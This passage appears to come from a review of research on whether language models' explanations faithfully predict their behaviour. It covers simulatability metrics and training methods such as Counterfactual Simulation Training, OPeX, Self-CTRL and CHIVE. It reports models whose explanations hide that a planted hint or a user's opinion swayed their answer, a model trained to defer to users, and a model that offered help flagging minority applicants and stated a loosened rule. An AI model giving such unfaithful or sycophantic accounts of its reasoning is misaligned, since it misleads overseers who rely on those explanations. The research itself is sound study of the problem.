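These models are long out of date, and their scores are hard to interpret because the study had no condition without explanations. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and a well-informed simulator gets many more, even without an explanation. The study's other results don't depend on this baseline. Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with people's ratings of plausibility (0.012 for plausibility, compared with 0.388 between raters). So training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

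### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing baseline. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. She was in her thirties, had a bachelor's degree and an entry-level sales job, earned under $3,000 a month, and had joined within the past two years. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude pointed to low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education.

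The related employee had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. A simulator reading GPT-5.2's explanation should predict that GPT-5.2's answer will change, because the employee's tenure is no longer short. A simulator reading Claude's explanation should predict that Claude's answer will stay the same, because the mismatch between education and pay has grown. Both predictions were correct.

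For each pair of inputs, the simulator sees x, the model's answer to x, and x′. It predicts the answer to x′ once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the net share of a simulator's errors that explanations remove. If a simulator predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 79 with them, it makes 9 fewer errors out of 30, so NSG is 30%. A rise from 90 to 93 gives the same score, because it removes 3 of 10 errors. But each extra correct guess there moves NSG by 10 percentage points, so the score is unreliable when the baseline is high. A negative score means that the explanations made the simulator less accurate.

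The study used 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six were tables of real or realistic records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and staff leaving a company. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row from the same table that differed in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way. Eighteen task models explained their answers. Four of them also acted as simulators, along with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

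Explanations helped for all 18 task models. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, averaged over the simulators. The last column is the share of explanations with which all five simulators guessed wrong.

| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
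| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Across all 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the larger commercial models did no better than the smaller ones. Even a perfect simulator could not reach 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. From repeated answers, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

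The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of about 34%), and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (about 23%). A stronger simulator makes fewer mistakes without explanations, and explanations apparently also correct a smaller share of them.

Some of the gain comes from fewer false predictions of change. When the task model's answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. An explanation can reduce these errors by showing that the altered features don't affect the model's answer. It could also do so merely by arguing strongly for the original answer, which would bring back the shortcut of repeating that answer.

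### Explanations that misled every simulator

GPT-5.2's answer to one of the driving dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The explanation still implies continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its choice.

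Each model answered each version only once, so one reversal could be due to chance, though two are less likely to be. Explanations were least informative on these dilemmas, where NSG averaged 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so its explanations hurt predictions far more than they helped.

However, hidden social bias does not seem to cause most of the misleading cases. On the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age made it no more likely that every simulator would be wrong. On the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiotherapy made it 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use features relevant to the task.

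All five simulators were wrong after reading roughly 5–15% of the explanations. This share includes cases in which they would have been wrong without the explanation, so it is an upper limit on how often an explanation turned five correct predictions into five errors.

### Does it matter which model wrote the explanation?

A simulator might benefit from any reasonable argument for the original answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded simulators related to either the model that wrote the explanation or the model being predicted.

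| Family of the task model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations helped the simulator more than explanations from other models, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. But the other models' explanations delivered about 88–95% of the gain, so explanations help mostly by describing how a capable model would approach the case, and only a small part of the benefit is specific to the model that answered.

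That small part could also come from something other than self-knowledge. A model tends to reason in similar ways about similar inputs. If it stresses pay when it explains its decision about one employee, it will probably stress pay again when it assesses the next. Its explanation can then predict its later answers even if the model has no access to its internal state.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no privileged access in a related test. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. After this training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The test measured yes-or-no predictions rather than free-text explanations, so it doesn't contradict the advantage in the table, but it weakens the case for explaining that advantage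 by introspection.

### How the choice of related inputs decides the result

Every score of this kind depends on which inputs count as related. Mayne and colleagues identify three ways to choose them badly.

- **The change is too small.** Many earlier tests altered one feature at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. Claude's answer about the employee, for instance, depended on pay in relation to education.
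- **The changed input makes no sense.** When the researchers applied an earlier method to their own data, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. It also produced an executive earning under $3,000 a month, a combination that never occurs in the real data. A model's answer to such a case reveals little about its normal behaviour.
- **The simulator needs facts that the explanation doesn't supply.** Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The simulator understands the method, but it has to guess what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

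The last problem may be common. Poché and colleagues cite an extension of the test to longer generated texts, where explanations helped more on tasks that rely on skill than on tasks that rely on knowledge.

Pairing real records avoids incoherent inputs, but two features can change together, and then it can be hard to tell which one mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned over $50,000, and called her occupation the dominant factor. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise the same. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it was clearly incomplete, but this pair can't show which of the two changed the prediction.

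NSG also depends on how far x′ is from x. In a separate test of Qwen 3 32B on the six tables, the researchers let x′ differ from x in at most one, three or five features, and NSG fell each time they raised the limit. A study can therefore report higher scores by choosing closer inputs.

The same measure gives very different results on other material. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, applied NSG only to multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options, had changed the model's answer. NSG was −8.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and −19.0% for Gemma-4-12B, though only the Gemma result was clearly below zero. The explanations often left out the hint and argued for the answer on its merits, so a simulator would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

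On BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias, Luo and colleagues measured scores between 0.6% and 10.2% for three models. Mayne and colleagues had found 2.9% and 9.4% on the same dataset with other models. The gains of around 30% therefore apply to close variations on tabular cases, where an explanation can list the features that matter. They are a poor guide to cases where something the model doesn't mention influenced its answer.

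Karvonen and colleagues looked for suitable inputs in real conversations. In one, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers' system renamed the parameters a and b. The original names had caused the mistake, and an explanation that identified them as the cause would have let a simulator predict the effect of renaming them.

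Their procedure also addresses random variation and unclear causes. They count a change to the prompt as effective only if it shifts the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it shifts the rate by at most 15, and they discard everything in between. Language-model judges then remove edits that alter several things at once, along with behaviours that vary for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine being Sarah in one version and Anna in another. This filtering makes the test cleaner but limits it to behaviour with a simple cause.

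### Written rationales and verbalised attributions

Counterfactual simulation also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth compared models' own rationales with feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input influenced the output. Their attribution method altered parts of a Wikipedia passage and measured the effect on the model's answer. They then put the result into words, for example by writing "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and then quoting the most influential sentence.

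Each of the 1,204 pairs consisted of two questions about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, read an explanation of the model's answer to the first question, then predicted the model's answer to the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
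| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's rationale, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most for all three models, and a quoted sentence came second. The rewritten attributions read better than the fixed templates but added very little. The attribution itself did matter, since for Llama the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points on average, compared with only 4.5 for randomly chosen sentences.

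These gains are hard to interpret because the simulator's instructions included the questions and the first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quoted the passage could therefore supply the answer to the second question directly. This would favour whole-sentence explanations over single-word ones, regardless of what either revealed about the model.

One of the study's examples raises a similar doubt about the step-by-step reasoning. The second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning states that the passage doesn't mention that office. The simulator switched from a made-up date to "not answerable", which matched the model's output. But the reasoning's statement about the office nearly answers the second question, so leakage may account for part of the advantage.

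The results also varied with the simulator and the wording. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator for Llama, step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the most influential sentence added only 3.9. With GPT-5 mini as the simulator, giving the sentence and then naming the most influential word roughly halved the benefit for Llama, although the simulator could still read the whole sentence.

Hong and Roth's earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), ran a test similar to Mayne and colleagues', with people as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for reasoning and explanations. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation given to the user predicted behaviour better than the model's full reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, whereas the step-by-step rationales in Hong and Roth's study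 were about 30 to 35 words long. A short list of the factors that mattered may be easier to apply to a new case than a long record of how the model worked through the old one.

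## What happens when large language models are rewarded for rationales that let others predict them?

Small models and a weak simulator limited the 2020 game. Researchers can now use a large language model as the simulator and test a rationale on changed inputs, where stating the original label does little to help the simulator predict the model's answer. Several projects from 2026 use such tests as training rewards. The gains are largest when the model has to report a known kind of influence, such as a hint planted in the prompt, and much smaller on ordinary questions.

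### Rewarding the correct label or the model's own label

Some training methods reward a rationale for supporting the correct label, which is easy to confuse with rewarding it for revealing the model's own output. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained small question-answering models with a reward for the correct label. Their system, MARIO, writes a rationale and then an answer. Its "consistency" reward compares the predictions of two other models, one of which sees the rationale:

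consistency = P(y* | x, e) − P(y* | x)

Here y* is the correct answer. Replacing y* with the task model's output, ŷ, would make the reward a simulatability gain measured in probabilities. The two rewards agree when the model is right and conflict when it is wrong. In the hooded men example, where the classifier wrongly output "neutral", MARIO's reward would favour a rationale about facing the camera and posing, while a simulatability reward would favour the one about standing in the street. Ramnath and colleagues used the correct answer because they consider misleading rationales unhelpful to users.

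MARIO also rewards rationales that are plausible, avoid repetition and lead to a correct answer. The plausibility score comes from an 11-billion-parameter model that checks commonsense statements. The model being trained has only 0.7 billion parameters and starts by imitating rationales from GPT-3. It then writes new rationales, and the training program scores them, sorts them into bins and puts a marker for the bin in front of each one. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker, so at test time the researchers give it the markers for the highest scores.

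On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 57.6% with imitation alone to 65.1% with the better version of MARIO. Consistency, which can range from −1 to 1, rose only from −0.02 to 0.04. Annotators preferred MARIO's rationale to the imitation model's for 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. But they could see the correct answer when they judged the rationales, so their preferences don't show whether the rationales would help anyone predict the model's mistakes.

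### Comparing rationales for the same input

Two of the 2026 methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes several rationales for one input, and each receives a reward. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, gives the formula that turns a reward rᵢ into a training signal Aᵢ, called the advantage:

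Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four rationales for one input, and they receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 based on a simulator's predictions. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first rationale more probable and the last one less probable, and leaves the other two alone. Plain REINFORCE would make even the last rationale slightly more probable, because its reward is above zero. Comparing rationales for the same input also removes the effect of how easy that input is. GRPO normally adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which helps keep the rationales in ordinary language.

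*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO still gives every word in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which part of a rationale helped. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences when a group's rewards are nearly equal. GRPO does nothing about label leakage. If the highest-scoring rationale simply states the label, training will produce more rationales like it.

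As in eXTC's training, when all the sampled answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is common in classification, where there are only a few possible labels. In one experiment in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), the sampled answers disagreed on only 21.9% of the training examples. Rewarding honest rationales can have the same problem. If a model's rationales never mention that a hint influenced its answer, they all fail equally, and there is no honest rationale to reinforce.

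### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts get round this by having a language model rewrite the failed rationales. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, applies to chain-of-thought reasoning. All their questions have two possible answers. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats the last four:

1. **Make pairs of inputs.** In one version, the researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the changed input is the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or by asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture.
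2. **Sample answers.** The task model answers both inputs. It answers the original once if there is a cue and 16 times if the changed input is a general question.
3. **Score the reasoning.** A simulator reads the original question, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. The simulator also predicts without the reasoning, for comparison.
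4. **Rewrite the failures.** If none of the reasoning for an input passes, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. **Train on good and bad examples.** The model learns to make the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable.

The loss in the last step, apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, is:

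L = −R·log p(e⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4·R·log(1 − p(e⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here e⁺ is reasoning that passed, e⁻ is reasoning that failed, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that followed them. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right, so training concentrates on reasoning that clearly helped or misled it. This procedure is simpler than GRPO because it labels each piece of reasoning as good or bad instead of ranking it within a group.

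Rewriting supplies good examples that the model rarely produces itself. Hase and Potts describe a typical case with cues in which 80% of the initial reasoning passes and rewriting repairs 90% of the rest, so 98% of the training inputs have a good example.

One example uses an online post by a woman who ate a doughnut her husband had been saving. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, and answered no. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, it answered yes. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. The training rewards the model for disclosing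 the influence, whether or not it was right to defer to the user.

The reward can also make the model defer to cues more often. A simulator that sees only the answer rarely predicts that a cue mattered, so the reasoning that helps it most usually comes from cases where the cue did change the answer. Giving those cases extra weight trains the model to be influenced by cues as well as to report their influence. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, while higher weights could raise it. They also mixed the model's original answers to the changed inputs into the training data to keep those answers stable.

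### Results with planted cues

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of whether a simulator can detect a cue's influence. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A simulator that always predicted no influence would therefore be right 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts use the G-mean instead:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

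The simulator that never reports an influence has a G-mean of zero. One that detects a quarter of the influenced answers and correctly labels all the others as uninfluenced has a G-mean of 50%.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the simulator had detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and detected 87% afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced ones. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote. The table gives some of the other results, in per cent:

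| Model | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | MMLU | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | School science questions (ARC) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 24.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, types of cue not used in training | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, types of cue not used in training | 35 | 70 |
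| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues in favour of an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The training transferred well to new subjects and new wordings of the cue. Before training, the largest Qwen model's explanations were no more open about cues than the smallest model's, but they improved more. However, the 235-billion-parameter model did not clearly beat one with 30 billion parameters.

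Instructions helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described exactly how the simulation test worked, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made almost no difference.

Rewriting was also about five times as fast as reinforcement learning alone. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% on MMLU in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone, with eight answers sampled per question, needed more than ten hours, even though Hase and Potts gave it the simulator that suited it best. On new types of cue, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning alone stopped improving at around 67%. It also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept the length about the same, at 133.

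The failure with cues against an answer is harder to explain. One such cue was a fake code comment that marked an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained the model directly on these cues, it learned the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. They suggest that language models' known difficulty with negation may be the cause. Explanations that acknowledge the influence of a professor's suggestion may still omit that a warning steered the model away from an answer.

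### Why the gain was 35 points with cues and 2 without

Training improved the simulator's accuracy on general changed questions by about 2 points, but the reasoning did not always account for the gain. The benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict from its original answer alone. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

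The gains of 35 and 2 points differ partly because they are on different measures, so they can't be compared directly. The 35-point gain is in G-mean, which starts low because simulators rarely infer that there is a cue. The 2-point gain is in ordinary accuracy, which was already above 70%.

The tasks also differ in what the model has to explain. When the prompt contains a cue, the model can see the feature that the test will remove, but with a general question it has to guess which of many features will change. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue to the changed input, so that the model had to guess which cue to discuss and describe its effect in advance. If it described how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer and the changed question cited a professor instead, the reasoning didn't help the simulator.

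General questions also gave the model fewer good examples to learn from. Rewriting explanations for questions with cues succeeded almost every time, usually just by adding a sentence about the cue. On general questions, the success rate reached only 70–80% after ten attempts. The task models' answers to these questions were also often uncertain, and an explanation can't help anyone predict a random change of answer.

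To make the general test harder, the researchers kept changed questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the task model's. This was difficult on MMLU, where the simulator could often predict the answer without any reasoning, leaving little room to improve. The two versions of the training also did not transfer to each other. A model that had learned to admit when cues influenced it was no easier to predict on general questions, so the larger result is best read as evidence about disclosing a familiar kind of influence.

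### OPeX: recovering old predictions and simulating new ones

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) presents OPeX, a separate explainer with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The reward has two parts. Recoverability measures whether the explanation lets a reader recover the explained model's predictions on examples already seen, and simulatability is measured on unseen inputs.

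Suppose a model has approved or rejected ten loan applications. The explanation "It rejects anyone who earns under $30,000" has high recoverability if it reproduces those ten decisions, and high simulatability if it also predicts the next ten. A list of the ten decisions would have perfect recoverability but would not help predict decisions on new applications. Simulatability is therefore useful for detecting overfitting, and recoverability for detecting vague rules that happen to fit some new cases.

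OPeX scored about 0.99 for recoverability and 0.85 for simulatability across tasks with structured data and with text. It outperformed GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, chain-of-thought methods, an earlier explainer called MaNtLE and explanations written by people. The comparison with human explanations supports the case for optimising predictions directly, because a person who explains why a label is correct has no special knowledge of how the model behaves. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, so the results are weak evidence of how OPeX would rank against current ones.

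The 0.85 is a level of performance, not a gain, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. Malladi and Srivastava also report that, in one study, the explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over strong baselines. This matters because a reward from a model simulator could easily have produced explanations that only models can use, as happened with Treviso and Martins's word messages on SNLI.

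### Self-CTRL: changing the explanation or the behaviour

If a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. In the 2020 game, the simulator's reward changed only the rationale, whereas *Self-CTRL* deliberately allows training to change either. The explanations in *Self-CTRL* describe how the model handles a class of inputs, so they are more like rules than rationales for single predictions.

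The model produces an explanation e and a behaviour y in separate conversations, without seeing one while it writes the other. A consistency function, φ, gives a high score when the explanation predicts the behaviour. Training minimises the negative of the average score:

L = −E[φ(e, y)]

The researchers split this into a loss that changes only the behaviour and one that changes only the explanation, then combine them:

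L = λ·L_behaviour + (1 − λ)·L_explanation

The parameter λ sets whether the model learns to fit its explanations to its existing behaviour (λ = 0) or its behaviour to its explanations (λ = 1). A variant of GRPO trains the explanations by sampling several and comparing each with the same reference behaviour. It trains the behaviour by comparing several responses with the same reference explanation.

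#### The coin experiment

The researchers first tested the method on a task with exact answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. When asked to flip a coin 100 times, the model wrote a string of heads and tails. They also trained it to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but gave it only example flips for the other 50.

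Self-CTRL then trained the model's explanations on 40 of those 50 coins and left 10 for testing. The training program never revealed the true probability. It took a sample of the model's own flips, with h heads and t tails, and scored the probability p that the model stated:

φ = [h·log p + t·log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If the model's sample has 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores about −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The statement that matches what the model did scores best.

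The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 if every stated probability is exact and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the 10 test coins, R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so practice in describing some of its behaviour helped the model describe behaviour it had never practised describing. A model told the true probabilities for all 90 other coins reached 0.62.

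This was a small test, with ten coins and one training run. On the 40 coins used in training, R² against the true probabilities reached only 0.60, compared with 1.00 for the model that had been told those probabilities. The model's self-descriptions were still far from exact, even for a behaviour that a single number can summarise.

#### Rules about refusals

The second experiment used requests that a model might refuse, taken from a dataset called SpecEval. The researchers grouped them into ten categories, such as requests that invite hate speech. For each category, they asked the model to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not write, then compared these rules with its responses.

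No formula can score how well a response matches a rule, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the model, each told to favour or reject a different ethical theory. The jurors judged whether the response followed the rule. The researchers expected them to disagree about a vague rule such as "be safe" and to agree about a precise one. They had wanted the jurors to predict the response from the rule, which would have been a true simulation test, but the predictions varied too little to guide training. They consider the use of judgements instead of predictions the method's biggest limitation.

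A model can also achieve perfect consistency trivially, by stating that it refuses everything and then doing so. In earlier attempts, the model had often settled on "be safe" for every category. The researchers therefore rewarded it for engaging with a request unless its rule called for refusal.

They tested the trained models with Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside auditor. In one test, it predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, first with the model's rule and then without it. Comparing the two sets of predictions gives a normalised simulatability gain (NSG). In another test, it read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule was accurate. They measured safety with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

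| Training | NSG | Refused when the rule said it should | Successful attacks on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations only (λ = 0) | 81% | 92% | Below 15% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only (λ = 1) | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Before training, the model usually didn't refuse requests when its rules implied that it would. Explanation training raised the accuracy of the auditor's refusal predictions from 36% to 92%, and the model still answered 99% of the requests that its rule implied it would answer.

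In one example, a user asked the model to look through university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with "traditional values". Before explanation training, the model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway. After training, it still offered to help, and its rule prohibited only severe harms, such as recipes for explosives. The new rule more accurately describes what the model will do, and it also reveals a weak policy. For requests about giving AI systems authority over people, the trained model's rule prohibited hacking instructions and descriptions of suicide methods, which are unrelated to that category.

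Some of the gain may therefore come from a simple message that the model refuses extreme requests and answers almost everything else. If the model usually answers borderline requests, that message would be enough to predict its response to most of them. The message is true and useful, but the model could give it without understanding how it treats each category.

Behaviour training, by contrast, made the model much safer but made its rules less helpful to the auditor than no rules at all, because the responses changed while the rules stayed vague. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. A comparison model, trained on a judge's view of its responses without any stated rule, did slightly better on the auditor's new requests, so the explanations may have contributed little to the improvement in safety. Behaviour training is also unsuitable for understanding an existing classifier,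 because it produces a different one.

The reward can only test a rule if the training data contains cases on both sides of it. Qwen3-8B refused very few requests, so the jury had almost no refusals to check the model's rules against, and a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues reached a less encouraging result when they trained models to explain naturally occurring behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, finds the causes of unexpected responses by experiment:

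1. The model being studied answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour.
4. An independent judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

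An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy. In another case, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows and said it did so because the show was famous. The model chose the show all 30 times when the show was first on the list, but only 4 times out of 30 when it was last.

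The researchers used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. One set of models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The other set learned to write a full report of the causes, the experiments that supported them and the explanations that the experiments had ruled out. Both sets learned by imitating known answers, without a reward from a simulator.

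After yes-or-no training, the models predicted the effects of edits in new investigations about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. They also got better at recognising planted hints, which their training had not included.

Training on full explanations did not give consistent gains. Karvonen and colleagues tested how accurately five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made predictions with the explanations and from the conversation alone. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong. The strong simulators had more accuracy to lose by following them, since they could often have predicted the outcome from the conversation alone.

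The planted hints show what Qwen3-8B had learned. In this test, a user gives an opinion on a moral question, and the model's answer agrees with it. In half the cases the opinion changed the answer, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer anyway. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B said that the opinion had influenced it:

| Question and training | When the opinion mattered | When it didn't |
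|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Yes or no, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Open explanation, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Open explanation, trained | 84% | 82% |

After training on full explanations, the smaller model attributed its answers to the user's opinion almost every time, whether or not that opinion had mattered, so it had learned the form of a good explanation but not when it applied. The larger model did better. Its accuracy across all the planted hints rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% Opus achieved when asked to explain the same answers.

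These tests may underestimate what the models learned. A real conversation contains many possible causes of a decision, and a correct explanation may not address the edit the simulator is asked about. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models consistently named it more often. They treat this result as preliminary, because the same system produced both the training explanations and the test answers.

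It is also difficult to improve a strong simulator's predictions. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, and none of them helped. The tools often identified the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to explain. For example, a model might be trained to report that it answers A with a hint and B without it. If the training also makes it ignore the hint, the report becomes false. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compared trained models' explanations with their old and new behaviour, and found that the explanations changed with the behaviour even though the training examples still described the original model. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalising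 changes in Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour during yes-or-no training. The penalty kept the behaviour almost constant but did not improve the predictions, so outdated training examples were probably not limiting their accuracy.

The results on full explanations do not directly contradict those of Hase and Potts or *Self-CTRL*, whose rewards depended on whether an explanation matched the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to reproduce reports, without penalising confident but false claims about new conversations. CHIVE's measured outcomes could be used to penalise such claims, although each investigation tests only a few of the edits that an explanation can cover.

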